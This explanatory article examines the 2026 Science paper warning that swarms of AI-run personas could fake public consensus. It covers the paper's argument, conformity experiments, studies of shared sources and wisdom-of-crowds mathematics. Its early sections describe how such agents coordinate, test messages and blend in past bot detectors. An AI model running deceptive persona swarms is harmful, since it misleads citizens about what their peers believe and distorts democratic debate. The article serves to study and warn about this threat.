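# Synthetic consensus: the argument that AI swarms harm democracy by faking public agreement

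## What did the Science paper and its companion essay warn of?

Synthetic consensus is the false appearance that many independent people agree, when a single person or organisation controls the accounts involved. Companies and political campaigns have long passed off organised efforts as spontaneous grassroots support, a practice called astroturfing, but doing so on a large scale took staff, money and time. In January 2026 a group of 22 researchers warned that artificial intelligence could make most of that unnecessary, and that this would harm democracies.

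*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* appeared in *Science* on 22 January as a Policy Forum, a short article that argues a position on a policy question. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) ran no experiment but drew on existing research to argue that coordinated groups of AI-run accounts could infiltrate online communities and fake agreement there. Daniel Thilo Schroeder, a research scientist at the Norwegian institute SINTEF, and Jonas Kunst, a professor of communication at BI Norwegian Business School, led the work. Their coauthors include psychologists who study misinformation, network scientists, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Maria Ressa.

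Another coauthor, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, then wrote a shorter, blunter essay for his newsletter with the two leaders, Schroeder and Kunst. *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* has the subtitle "When AI Can Fake Majorities, Democracy Slips Away".

The technology behind the warning is the language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text that can write a fluent reply to almost anything. An operator turns a model into an agent by giving it a goal, a memory and the means to act (logging in to an account, reading a thread, posting, checking the replies). A persona is the invented person that an agent posts as, with a name, a photograph, a home town and a history of opinions. One operator can run many agents, each with its own persona, and have them work together.

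### What counts as a swarm

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm by five properties. Its agents keep lasting identities and memories, so a persona who complains about hospital waiting times in March can still be complaining in June. They coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content. They adapt in real time to engagement, platform signals and people's replies. They need very little human oversight. They can also operate on more than one platform.

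The older tool is the copy-and-paste botnet, a set of automated accounts that repeat a message on a manually set schedule until the platform's ranking system counts the repetition as popularity. Investigators learned to detect these accounts with software that looks for activity so similar that independent users would be unlikely to produce it by chance. Personas with their own faces, slang and irregular hours would show much less of that similarity, even while they all pushed the same message.

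The authors also describe how a swarm might run. Each agent adjusts to the conversation around it and periodically synchronises with a central node, which updates the campaign's story. Other software maps who is connected to whom, picks out communities worth entering and works out what their members already believe. The agents try many versions of a message, see which ones get a response and spread the most successful. Marketers call this A/B testing, and the authors think a swarm with good enough feedback could run millions of small trials. The personas can also stay in a community for years, because software does not tire, and gradually change its language and identity.

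The five-part definition of a swarm doesn't mention agreement. Faking consensus is one thing an operator might do with a swarm, and harassing a journalist is another. Fake consensus doesn't require a swarm either, as the paper notes that rudimentary botnets already copy messages to simulate it. So an investigator who finds either a swarm or synthetic consensus can't assume the other is present.

The definition also excludes any operation in which a person approves every post, however many fake accounts it runs, because it would fail the condition about oversight. Partly for this reason, the coauthors have given different accounts of whether swarms exist yet. Marcus and colleagues wrote of "today's swarms, now emerging" and called the danger "not hypothetical", citing among other cases a Russia-linked farm of 968 AI-enhanced accounts that the US Justice Department said it had disrupted in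 2024. In *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), a University of British Columbia press release issued a week after the *Science* article, the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown, also a coauthor, described full-scale swarms as still theoretical. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on influence operations in Africa, still described them as a "plausible near-future escalation". These statements are compatible if "swarm" means all five parts of the definition in one case and only some of them in the other, but someone who read only the essay would think that swarms already existed.

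### The argument step by step

Neither text numbers its argument. Laid out in order, it has five steps, and the support for them is uneven.

1. One operator speaks as many people. The ingredients of this step have the best documentation. The authors cite studies in which language models expanded propaganda output without making it less credible, and in which people rated machine-written falsehoods as more human-like than falsehoods written by humans. The full-sized version is a projection: a single adversary, they write, "could" operate thousands of personas.

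2. Readers take the voices as independent. This is largely a projection too. The authors expect realistic avatars and varied posting habits to get past detectors, and they say that users often cannot tell sophisticated bots from genuine activity. The studies of human-like text help here, though only so far. A reader may find every one of forty posts perfectly human and still suspect that one office wrote them all.

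3. Readers change their views because their peers seem to agree. The authors state this as a plain fact: citizens "update opinions according to peer norms more than evidence". The printed article gives no reference for the sentence. Psychologists have studied conformity for decades, so the claim does not come from nowhere, but "more than evidence" is a strong way to put it.

4. The crowd's judgement loses its value. Here the authors appeal to the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of many combined independent judgements to be more accurate than most single ones. If the judgements share a hidden source, combining them gains little. This is an argument from theory, and the authors offer no measurement of a swarm doing it to a real public.

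5. Public deliberation suffers. Citizens debate, vote and press their representatives on the basis of a public opinion that somebody has partly invented. The authors present this step as a projection that depends on circumstances.

They call the routes from swarms to democratic harm "conditional claims", most likely to come true where platforms reward coordinated messaging, do little to establish where it came from, and earn their money from engagement. As they point out, this describes most large social media platforms at present. They also name trends that might reduce the harm, such as people moving to smaller communities and relying more on verified news outlets.

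One piece of evidence in the article is weaker support for step 3 than it looks. The article says that language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings, citing an experiment by Thomas Costello and two of the article's coauthors, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. In that experiment, conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. This shows that a single AI can change someone's mind in a one-on-one conversation. The argument about synthetic consensus also requires that many AIs can change minds by looking like a crowd, which the experiment didn't test.

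The main example Schroeder and colleagues give from before generative AI is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed organisation that ran a large operation on Twitter with human staff in 2016. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues do not accept that the operation simply failed, since it also aimed to spread uncertainty and distrust. They use it to illustrate the limits of cost, pace and experimentation that human operators face and that AI might lift. This is a reasonable reading, but it means the case for alarm cannot rest on the record of earlier campaigns. If swarms persuade people where the Internet Research Agency did not, it will be because of what sets them apart, which is their ability to blend in, learn and persist.

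### Following the crowd and learning from it

The article makes two claims about what fake agreement does to people. The more familiar one is that a swarm can forge the signals people take from their peers about what is normal and acceptable. It may plant the same story in many separate communities, so that support seems to come from all sides, and have its personas like one another's posts to make the story look popular. The article calls the result a "mirage" of grassroots agreement across parties.

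They also write that, "beyond social norms", the fake consensus "directly undermines human cognitive information processing". Other people's agreement is often good evidence, so it is reasonable to rely on it. Citizens may therefore overestimate how much an artificial consensus tells them.

Suppose forty accounts in a town's online forum report that the tap water smells of chemicals. One resident thinks this is nonsense but keeps quiet because she does not want to be the only person defending the water company. Psychologists call this normative influence, which means following others to fit in or avoid disapproval. Her neighbour does not care what the forum thinks of him, but he reasons that forty separate people are unlikely to imagine the same smell, so he buys bottled water. This is informational influence, which means following others because their agreement seems to be evidence. His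 reasoning is sound, but if one operator wrote all forty posts, he has at most one person's report, and quite possibly no genuine report at all.

The second claim is more worrying because independence of mind is no protection against it. A person can train herself to resist peer pressure, but it is much harder to discount testimony correctly without knowing which witnesses are real. The error is also expected to spread as citizens repeat the story in good faith. Deleting the forty accounts would not undo what real people had already passed on, such as the neighbour's warning to his sister.

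Not every coauthor gives both claims equal weight. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies how conventions form in groups of people and of AI agents, told his university, City St George's in London, that the article was about a shift "from persuasion to the manipulation of perceived social norms". In his newsletter post *When consensus becomes cheap*, he distinguished the two more sharply, writing that false information is meant to change what people believe about reality, while manufactured consensus is meant to change what they believe about other people. The distinction is helpful and fits the resident who kept quiet, but it does not quite fit her neighbour, whose false belief about other people gave him a false belief about the water.

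Baronchelli adds that once everyone knows crowds are easy to fake, anyone can dismiss a real movement as fake, even if no fake crowd has deceived anyone.

### Independence before truth

The essay builds its case on the wisdom-of-crowds passage, which fills part of one paragraph in *Science*. Marcus and colleagues concede that no democracy can guarantee perfect truth. They argue that democratic deliberation depends on "something more fragile: the independence of voices", which collapses when one operator can speak "through thousands of masks". They compare the old botnet to a megaphone, which makes one voice louder, and the swarm to a "coordinated social organism", which passes for a community.

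If the paper and essay are right, a swarm could do harm without spreading falsehoods about the subject under discussion. It could spread an accurate statistic, or an opinion such as "this mayor has to go", which no fact-checker could mark true or false, and still deceive people about how many of their fellow citizens hold the view. The defences in both texts therefore focus on who is speaking and whether accounts are secretly coordinated, much more than on whether the posts are true.

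The essay is less precise than the article about when the wisdom of crowds works. It says that the crowd must consist of "distinct individuals", whereas the article says that the effect depends on "independence between judgments". Ten thousand distinct individuals who all read the same newspaper share a source of error, so their judgments are not independent. A swarm breaks both conditions, so the distinction isn't needed to see what is wrong with a swarm. But it matters for judging how much of the wisdom of crowds was intact before swarms, and the article admits that influence operations had already weakened the independence of online opinion.

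### From preprint to print

The article published in *Science* is more cautious than the October 2025 preprint, which called synthetic consensus the "immediate effect". The article drops that phrase. It still lists synthetic consensus first among the harms, but under the heading of conditional claims, and it adds that the effects "may attenuate" where governance or platform design removes the incentives.

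The closing paragraphs also became more cautious. The preprint described a brief opportunity for democracies to pull AI-enabled influence operations "back from the brink", while the printed article describes an opportunity to "proactively manage the challenges". The preprint's claim that with the right measures "we can blunt the most destabilizing tactics" became "we may be able to mitigate the most substantial risks". The printed article also dropped a reference to a choreography "already mastered by AI swarms", which assumed that such swarms were already operating. Kunst was similarly cautious in the UBC release, saying "We're not predicting outcomes, but the capability curve is clear".

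### Who calls it the main danger?

The *Science* article lists synthetic consensus among several harms and does not rank them by size or likelihood. Its running text uses the phrase once, and the page designers repeated it in a pull quote. The article also warns of tailored falsehoods that keep social groups apart, the flooding of the web with material meant for future AI models to absorb ("LLM grooming"), mass harassment of critics and officials, and a loss of trust that drives people into private channels or silence. The remaining harms are a drift of attention towards celebrities and elites, targeted efforts to mobilise voters or keep them at home, and a slow undermining of courts and electoral bodies that could make "emergency" rule acceptable. *The New Influence War*, a summary from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard for another coauthor, Amit Goldenberg of Harvard Business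 School, likewise describes a "cascade" of harms in which synthetic consensus is one early part.

The ranking of synthetic consensus as the main danger comes from the publicity. The Max Planck Society's *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy* has the strongest version, in the key points at the top: "The main danger is synthetic consensus". Further down, it says that, according to the article, "the central risk is not only false content, but synthetic consensus". The same sentence appears in the release from City St George's and in the University of Konstanz's *The next generation of disinformation* (2026). Wording this close almost certainly means that the three institutions worked from a shared press text, so they should count as one source.

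The lead authors say something similar in their own names. "The danger isn't only false content — it's synthetic consensus", Schroeder said in the UBC release. In BI Norwegian Business School's *AI swarms threaten democracy* (2026), Kunst said the danger was "no longer just fake news" but the collapse of independent voices when one actor controls thousands of profiles. Together with the essay, these statements make it fair to attribute the emphasis to Schroeder, Kunst and Marcus, but not to all 22 authors.

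Even the lead authors make a weaker claim than the one in the Max Planck headline. Both men compare synthetic consensus with false content, and say that people have worried too much about falsehood alone. Neither compares it with harassment, the poisoning of AI training data or the loss of trust in elections, and it would have to outweigh all of those to be the main danger.

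## Why do people follow an apparent majority?

Social proof means treating what others believe or do as evidence of what is true or proper. The psychologist Robert Cialdini popularized the term in the 1980s, but experimenters had been studying the habit with made-up majorities since the early twentieth century. They asked students for an opinion, later told them what most of their peers supposedly thought, and asked again. Many students moved towards the invented consensus.

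Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, wondered whether those students had changed their minds or were just giving the answers they thought a good subject should give. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes his own experiment, in which the right answer was obvious.

### Asch's lines

In an experiment by Asch, seven to nine male students looked at a card with one line and a card with three, and each in turn said aloud which of the three matched the single line. People who do this alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. But all except one of the students were following Asch's instructions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. The remaining student answered near the end and had to decide whether to agree with them.

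Asch tested 123 students this way, and they gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never gave in, while some gave in on nearly every round. Because the students didn't follow the majority in nearly two-thirds of their answers, the claim in *Science* that citizens follow peer norms "more than evidence" goes further than even Asch's result.

Asch then varied the size of the majority. Students facing one opponent erred 3.6% of the time, those facing two 13.6%, and those facing three 31.8%. Adding more opponents had little further effect, and 15 produced no more errors than three. Unanimity mattered far more. When one other person in the room answered correctly, students made only a quarter as many errors. Errors also fell, to 9%, when the dissenter chose a line that was worse than the majority's. But if an ally answered correctly for six rounds and then joined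 the majority, the student gave in about as often as if he had faced a unanimous group from the start.

If this carries over to online conversations, a thousand personas in one thread would put little more pressure on a reader than a handful would. Real people who disagree would be the operator's problem, because a public forum is rarely unanimous unless somebody drives the dissenters away.

Later experiments have reproduced the basic finding. Macmillan's textbook section *14.2 Effects of Others' Examples and Opinions* reports some decline in conformity in North America after the 1950s and some variation between cultures, but considerable conformity wherever researchers have run the experiment. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people in *The power of social influence* (2023) and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers.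 When they used political statements instead of lines, people went along with the group 38% of the time.

### Fitting in and finding out

Asch interviewed his students afterwards. Some of those who gave in had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right". Others didn't want to spoil his results, or thought their disagreement was a sign of some defect in themselves that they had to hide. Some students who never gave in had also come to believe that the majority was right, but thought it their duty to report what they saw. So a person's public answer doesn't always show whether the majority has convinced them.

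Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, then at New York University, named the two kinds of influence normative, for fitting in, and informational, for treating agreement as evidence. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), they noted that the two usually occur together and tried to separate them by changing which participants could see each other.

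Some of their 101 students did Asch's task face to face with three accomplices. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing a button, and watched a panel of lights that supposedly showed the answers of three fellow students. A hidden accomplice controlled the lights for all three, so the consensus these students saw was synthetic.

Each student faced a wrong majority in 24 rounds. Those who sat face to face made an average of 7.1 errors in the majority's direction, and those behind partitions made 5.9. People judging the lines alone make almost none. Most of the influence therefore remained when nobody could see the student's face or hear his voice. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that people were using the others' answers as information. Some of the remaining influence was probably still normative, because many of the students hadn't realised that their answers were anonymous.

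Pressure to fit in grew once the students had something in common. Deutsch and Gerard told one set of students behind the partitions that they were a team, and that the five most accurate of 20 teams would win theatre tickets. Errors more than doubled, to 12.5, although the prize was for accuracy. Nearly half of these students mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, which nobody did in the version without teams.

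Commitment had the opposite effect. Students behind partitions who first wrote their own answer on a signed sheet that they would hand in made only 1.4 errors. Even writing it on a pad that they wiped clean after each round reduced errors to 3.9.

Someone who reads a forum without posting, much like the students behind the partitions, faces little pressure from others but can still learn from what they seem to think. Regular members of a close community are more like the team, so personas that have spent years in a community would be more worrying than strangers who arrive all at once. People who have already argued for their view under their own names should be the hardest to sway.

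### What fake popularity does online

Online, people often see a majority as a number, such as a vote count or a star rating. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested what happens when somebody tampers with that number. They worked with a news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive one fake up-vote, one fake down-vote or neither. Sinan Aral told MIT News that the random assignment was necessary because a comment with a high score may simply be a good comment.

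The first person to see a comment with a fake up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it than the first person to see an untouched one. Later readers didn't correct the inflated score, and these comments finished with ratings 25% higher on average. Taylor (2013), in a *Science* paper on social influence bias, calls this path dependence, meaning that a comment's final rating depends partly on where it started.

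Fake down-votes didn't have the same effect, because other users corrected them. This suggests that it would be easier for a swarm to make a view look popular than to bury one. That may not hold everywhere, though, because users of this site already tended to vote up rather than down, and the effect of the fake up-votes varied with the topic. Muchnik and colleagues attributed the inflated scores partly to changed opinions and partly to more people voting. They measured votes on comments, which take little effort to cast, and not what readers came to believe about the news.

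Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts studied popularity in music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Their website offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the rest among eight parallel "worlds", each starting with no downloads. These participants also saw how many times earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song.

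Different songs won in different worlds, and the gap between hits and failures was wider than among people who chose alone. If download counts merely helped people find good music, much the same songs should have won in every world. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by 52metro, which came 26th among people choosing alone, first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still had some effect. The researchers wrote, in a line Haldar quotes in *The difference between a herd and a crowd*, that the best songs never do very badly and the worst never do extremely well, "but almost any other result is possible".

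Those download counts were genuine. In *Leading the herd astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts faked them by turning the ranking upside down, so the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, as new visitors downloaded what others seemed to like. The very best songs recovered, however, and people downloaded less music overall. This experiment is closer to synthetic consensus than the 2006 one. It shows that real people will carry on an operator's fake trend without further help, but they keep their own taste and may lose interest if the crowd keeps recommending bad songs. With political opinions, people have fewer chances to find out that the recommendation was bad.

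### Do people check whether the voices are independent?

People who follow a majority because they think it is well informed should consider whether its members decided independently. Some students in Asch's experiments suspected that the others were "sheep" copying the first man to answer, which would make their agreement worth about one opinion, but they went along with it anyway. Richardson et al. (2025) describe the evidence as mixed on whether people guard against this kind of cascade.

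A few students showed signs of suspecting that the others were colluding against them, not just copying one another. Asch stopped the experiment in those cases and left their results out. His figures therefore come from people who believed that the majority was genuine, and can't show how a more suspicious public would behave.

Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, studied the simplest case of opinions that aren't independent, in which one person repeats himself. They told 177 students about a focus group of five New Jersey homeowners who had discussed whether the state should preserve open land. Some students read one comment in favour, from a man named Jim. Others read three, either from three different men or all from Jim. The students then estimated how many of the state's homeowners supported the idea.

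The average estimate was 57% after one comment from Jim, 66% after three comments from Jim, and 72% after comments from three men. Repetition by one man thus raised the estimate more than half as much as agreement among three. The pattern was the same among the 137 students who correctly remembered how many people's comments they had read, so losing track of who was speaking doesn't explain it. Weaver and colleagues think that repetition makes an opinion feel familiar, and that people take this familiarity as a sign that the opinion is common. Weaver told Science Update's *Opinion Repetition* (2007) that the effect was strongest in people who knew nothing beforehand about the group's preferences.

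The students were estimating what other people thought, and they may not have changed their own minds about open land. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, measured people's own confidence. Their participants read five invented articles about Japan's economy, four predicting that it would keep improving and one that it wouldn't. The four optimistic articles each cited a different expert for some participants, and all cited the same expert for others. A comparison group read one article on each side.

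Yousif and colleagues ran five versions of the experiment, each with 240 people. The table shows how much agreement raised people's confidence compared with the comparison group, in points on a 100-point scale.

| What participants read | Four separate sources | One shared source |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax plan | 12 | 11 |
| The economy articles, with a question about sources before the rating | 14 | 11 |
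| The economy articles, counting only people who had said separate sources are more believable | 20 | 14 |
| Reports of a bear at a high school | 23 | 4 |

In the first four rows, the difference between separate and shared sources was too small to be statistically significant. The fourth row is weaker evidence that there was no difference, because it covers only about 40 people in each group, and a gap of six points could easily be real. In the third row, people seemed to discount the shared source a little once the researchers excluded the most extreme answers. But people in those four rows never came close to counting a single expert only once.

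The exception was a student's claim to have seen a bear. When four articles all relied on that student, people gave the claim little more credit than if they had read it once. Yousif and colleagues suggest that people are better at discounting a shared source when the claim is about something anyone present could have seen.

The people in the economy experiment may also have been more reasonable than the results suggest. Four journalists might all pick the same economist because they know she is good, in which case their agreement is a reason to trust her. A swarm could exploit that inference by having four personas cite the same economist on one operator's orders, even though their agreement would be no evidence that she is good. So the experiment may exaggerate how irrational people are and still be a fair guide to how a swarm could mislead them.

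### When people do discount a shared source

Saoirse Connor Desai and her colleagues found that the illusion of consensus shrinks when people learn how the original sources used evidence to reach their conclusions, Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”* reports. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2022) used imitation social media posts in *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear*. They found that source independence affected how persuasive the posts were when it was clear that the cited source had shaped the poster's opinion, but the effect was very small.

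A small average effect can hide people who reason in opposite ways, so the same group tested each person many times. In *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types* (2024), Alister, Ransom and colleagues had 75 people judge 60 claims each. Every claim came with a post from each of four users, who either split two against two, agreed and cited separate sources, or agreed and cited the same source.

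All but three of the 75 people moved further when the four users agreed than when they split, typically by about 23 points out of 100. Whether the agreeing users had separate sources changed the average by only two points. 22% of people gave clearly more weight to separate sources, 8% gave more weight to a shared source, and the rest showed no detectable preference. *How Convincing Is a Crowd* (2025), the journal article by Alister and her colleagues on this work, reports the same broad pattern in 78 American adults.

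The results also count against the explanation for the bear study's result. Half of the 60 claims were "knowable", including some about things a bystander could have seen, but people were no better at discounting shared sources for those than for the others. The bear study used a single story, so its result may have depended on something particular to that story.

Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues noted in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025) that most earlier experiments had stopped at three or four voices. They showed people up to ten posts supporting genetically modified crops, each from a different news outlet. The outlets quoted different experts for one group and the same expert for the other. Confidence rose equally in both groups at first. It then kept rising among people who read different experts, but levelled off among those who read the same expert repeatedly.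 A second experiment with posts against the crops gave the same result.

People can therefore notice dependence if it becomes blatant enough. But although their confidence stopped growing, they kept what they had gained from the first few repetitions.

In all of these experiments, readers could see that the claims shared a source, because they knew that Jim had spoken three times or that the articles quoted one economist. A swarm's operator would hide this by giving each persona its own story and reasons. The forty complaints about tap water from the previous section would look to the neighbour like forty separate bear sightings. Even if he were excellent at discounting claims that share a source, he would have no reason to discount these.

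### Why following a majority is usually sensible

Deutsch and Gerard thought it unsurprising that people use one another's judgements as evidence, since everyone learns from birth that other people's perceptions are often reliable. They compared it to trusting a measuring instrument that has always been right. Nobody can personally check everything they need to know, such as whether a bridge is safe or what a minister has done in office.

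Oktar and Lombrozo, in *How aggregated opinions shape beliefs* (2025), review research on how people learn from polls, ratings and other summaries of opinion. A summary is more or less informative depending on how many people it covers, how reliable they are and how far their judgements depend on one another. People account for numbers and reliability fairly well. They change their beliefs more when a larger group disagrees with them, and they trust a majority that talked a question through more than one that an angry member bullied into agreement. But they give too little weight to dependence between judgements.

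In one experiment that Oktar and Lombrozo describe, people learned how many members of a game-show jury had called a statement true, then estimated the chance that it was true. Their answers came close to those of a simple rule from probability theory. If *k* out of *n* independent jurors say "true", and nothing else is known, the rule puts the chance at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With 3 jurors out of 10, the answer is 33%. If somebody adds 40 fake jurors who all say "true", the count becomes 43 out of 50 and the rule gives 85%. This estimate is wrong only because it counts the 40 fake jurors as independent.

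It is hard to work out how much to discount opinions that depend on one another, even for someone who knows where they came from. Such dependence can occasionally make a group more accurate, for example when a novice listens to an expert before giving an opinion.

### The case that people are not gullible

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are much harder to fool than psychologists and pundits have suggested, and are more often too stubborn than too trusting. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people compare what they hear with what they already believe, weigh the reasons, and look for signs that the speaker is competent and means well. He says this is why propaganda, election campaigns and advertising mostly fail, or succeed only with people who were already inclined to agree.

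This is a serious objection to any account in which a swarm simply tells the public what to think. Mercier and Olivier Morin reviewed the experiments on majorities in *Majority rules* (2019) and found that people generally take competence and goodwill into account and give their own opinion too much weight. But they found mixed evidence on whether people allow for the possibility that members of a majority did not form their opinions independently. The review therefore leaves open whether people have the weakness that synthetic consensus would exploit. A persona with years of friendly posts about the local school would also display the signs of competence and goodwill that people look for.

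His argument is stronger for opinions that people already hold. Oktar and Lombrozo report a study of 96 real controversies in science, morality, politics and religion, in which people learned how many others disagreed with them. On average, the true figure was about 25 percentage points higher than they had assumed. About 85% said this didn't make them question their view, and about 75% didn't change it at all. Campaigns that tell people what most scientists think have a small effect, between 0.1 and 0.3 standard deviations. The lower figure is about two points on a typical 100-point scale.

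Most of the experiments on independence used topics on which people had no settled view. Weaver and colleagues made up their New Jersey land issue, and Connor Desai and colleagues picked genetically modified crops because few people feel strongly about them. The effects of ten or twenty points in such studies may be a reasonable guide to how much a fake crowd could change opinions of a new planning proposal, an unknown candidate or a rumour about the water supply, but they are a poor guide for an issue like abortion.

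According to Oktar and Lombrozo, people who disagree with a crowd may dismiss its opinion by deciding that the others are ignorant, biased or brainwashed, or that the question is a matter of taste. They may also expect to lose friends if they change their minds. In experiments, voters drift towards candidates who lead in the polls, but field studies have given mixed results. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, so people elsewhere may be more or less likely to follow a majority.

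Being stubborn about their beliefs protects people less against normative influence, because they can act on a mistaken idea of what others think without changing their own opinion. Oktar and Lombrozo cite research on a fraternity whose members overestimated how willing the others were to discriminate against racial minorities. The members then discriminated, partly to conform to a norm that was weaker than they thought.

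## How can faked agreement damage a society's judgement, beyond spreading falsehoods?

An apparent majority can sway one person, but a democracy also depends on how elections, polls and public debate combine the judgements of millions. A group can judge well even if most of its members know little. Schroeder and colleagues argue that faked agreement weakens this ability, because the wisdom of crowds "depends critically on independence between judgments". Simple mathematics supports much of their argument, but experiments on how groups reach judgements complicate it.

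### Why crowds are sometimes wise

In 1907 the English scientist Francis Galton published the results of a contest at a country fair where people had guessed the weight of an ox. Their combined guess was very close to the true weight. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* explains that errors cancel out when people guess independently and their errors fall evenly on both sides of the truth.

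Becker (2018) reviews later cases of pooled judgement in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*. In 1944 a researcher asked soldiers when the Second World War would end, and their average answer was more accurate than 85% of the individual answers. Radiologists who pool their readings of breast scans catch more cancers than one radiologist chosen at random.

Errors rarely cancel completely, because people share habits of thought that push them in the same direction. Even so, an identity called the diversity prediction theorem always holds:

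crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance between the individual guesses and the crowd's average. Suppose that 50% of a town's water pipes need replacing, and two residents guess 40% and 70%. Their squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250, and their diversity is 225. The crowd's average guess is 55%, so its squared error is 25, which is 250 minus 225. Since diversity can't be negative, the crowd's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error. But the *Science* article defines the wisdom of crowds as a crowd beating an expert, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

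For choices between two options, the classic result is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it applies to majority votes by voters who are independent and competent, meaning that each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority of three voters is right 65% of the time, rising to 75% with 11 voters and 98% with 101. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right just 2% of the time.

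In *Jury Theorems*, Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, two theorists of collective decisions, defend the conclusion that larger groups are more reliable. Condorcet's theorem goes further and implies that a competent majority becomes practically infallible as the number of voters grows, but they call that result an artefact of unjustified premises.

### Fifty fake residents

Suppose the town must choose between two plans for repairing its pipes, and plan B will cost less over 20 years than plan A. On the town's forum, 100 residents say which plan they think is cheaper. Each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, and 60 choose B while 40 choose A. A newcomer with no opinion reads all the posts.

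A resident is 1.5 times as likely to favour B if B is cheaper than if A is cheaper (0.6 divided by 0.4). Each post for B should therefore multiply the newcomer's odds on B by 1.5, and each post for A should divide them by 1.5. The 40 posts for A cancel 40 of the posts for B, leaving 20. She started with even odds, so she ends with odds of 1.5 to the power of 20, or about 3,300 to 1 in favour of B.

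Now suppose an operator adds 50 personas who favour A. The newcomer counts 90 posts for A and 60 for B. If she treats them all as independent, A's lead of 30 gives odds of 1.5 to the power of 30, or about 190,000 to 1, in its favour. She is more confident in A, the wrong answer, than she would have been in B, the right one, if she had seen only the genuine posts.

None of the 50 posts has to contain a false statement about the pipes. One persona might point out that A costs less in the first year, and another might quote a real engineer who prefers it.

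A group of 100 such residents would produce a majority for the cheaper plan 97% of the time. If 50 fake accounts always took the other side, at least 76 of the 100 real residents would have to be right for the cheaper plan to win, which would happen less than 0.1% of the time. Personas can reverse the count on the forum, but they can't vote in an election, so they can change its result only by changing the minds of real voters such as the newcomer.

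The personas would do some damage even if they supported the right plan. With 110 posts for B and 40 for A, the newcomer would put the odds on B at about two trillion to one. She would be right, but so overconfident that she might ignore good evidence against B later.

These odds exaggerate the effect on a real person. The newcomer has no opinion of her own, knows exactly how reliable her neighbours are and weighs their posts as evidence, as a statistician would. Most people give more weight to their own opinion, and less to a crowd's, than a statistician would. The example is therefore a better guide to the direction of the error than to its size.

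### Readers who are not fooled

A second newcomer has heard that forums are full of fake accounts, so he ignores every post. The operator hasn't deceived him about the pipes, but he is left at even odds because he also ignored the real residents, whose posts would have given him odds of 3,300 to 1 in favor of B.

He can't solve the problem by trusting every account a little less, because A would still lead 90 to 60. He needs to know how many accounts are fake and which side they are on. If he learned that exactly 50 were fake, all for A, he could subtract them and recover the real result.

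Suppose he thinks it equally likely that there are no fakes or 50 fakes for A. If A is cheaper and all 150 accounts are real, he should expect about 90 posts for A and 60 for B. If B is cheaper and 50 of the accounts are fake, he should expect the same split. If he sees that split, even perfect reasoning can't make him more than about 55% sure of B. This is true even if all 150 accounts are real, because he would see the same posts. The mere possibility of a swarm can therefore make genuine opinion almost useless as evidence.

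Schroeder and colleagues call something similar "epistemic vertigo". They suggest that some operators may want to be caught, because news of a fake crowd can confuse people as much as one that fools them. They also expect people to mistake real users for bots, and to discredit others by falsely calling them bots.

People who stop trusting ordinary accounts may turn to those with many followers or a verification badge. In the town, this might mean listening to three well-known residents instead of 100 unknown ones. If the three are no better informed than anyone else, their majority will be right 65% of the time, compared with 97% for the full hundred. To match the hundred, each of the three would have to be right about 90% of the time, which is unlikely unless they have relevant expertise, such as engineering.

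### A thousand voices worth twenty

So far the real residents have stayed independent, but a swarm could also make them less independent by giving many of them the same misleading material to read.

Statisticians measure this kind of dependence with a correlation, *r*. It is 0 when two people's errors are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall in perfect step. Suppose *n* residents guess what percentage of the pipes need replacing. Each guess has a standard deviation of *s*, which is a measure of how widely it tends to vary, and every pair of guesses has a correlation of *r*. The variance of their sum is *ns*² from the individual guesses plus *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*² from the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of their average:

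*s*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

With no correlation, this is *s*²/*n*, so the average becomes more precise as the crowd grows. With 1,000 people and a correlation of only 0.05, it is about 0.051*s*², roughly the same as for 20 independent people. If each guess typically misses by 20 points, the average of 1,000 guesses misses by about 0.6 points when they are independent and about 4.5 points with that correlation.

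The table shows how many independent people a correlated crowd is worth.

| Number of people | Correlation of 0.05 | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 1 |

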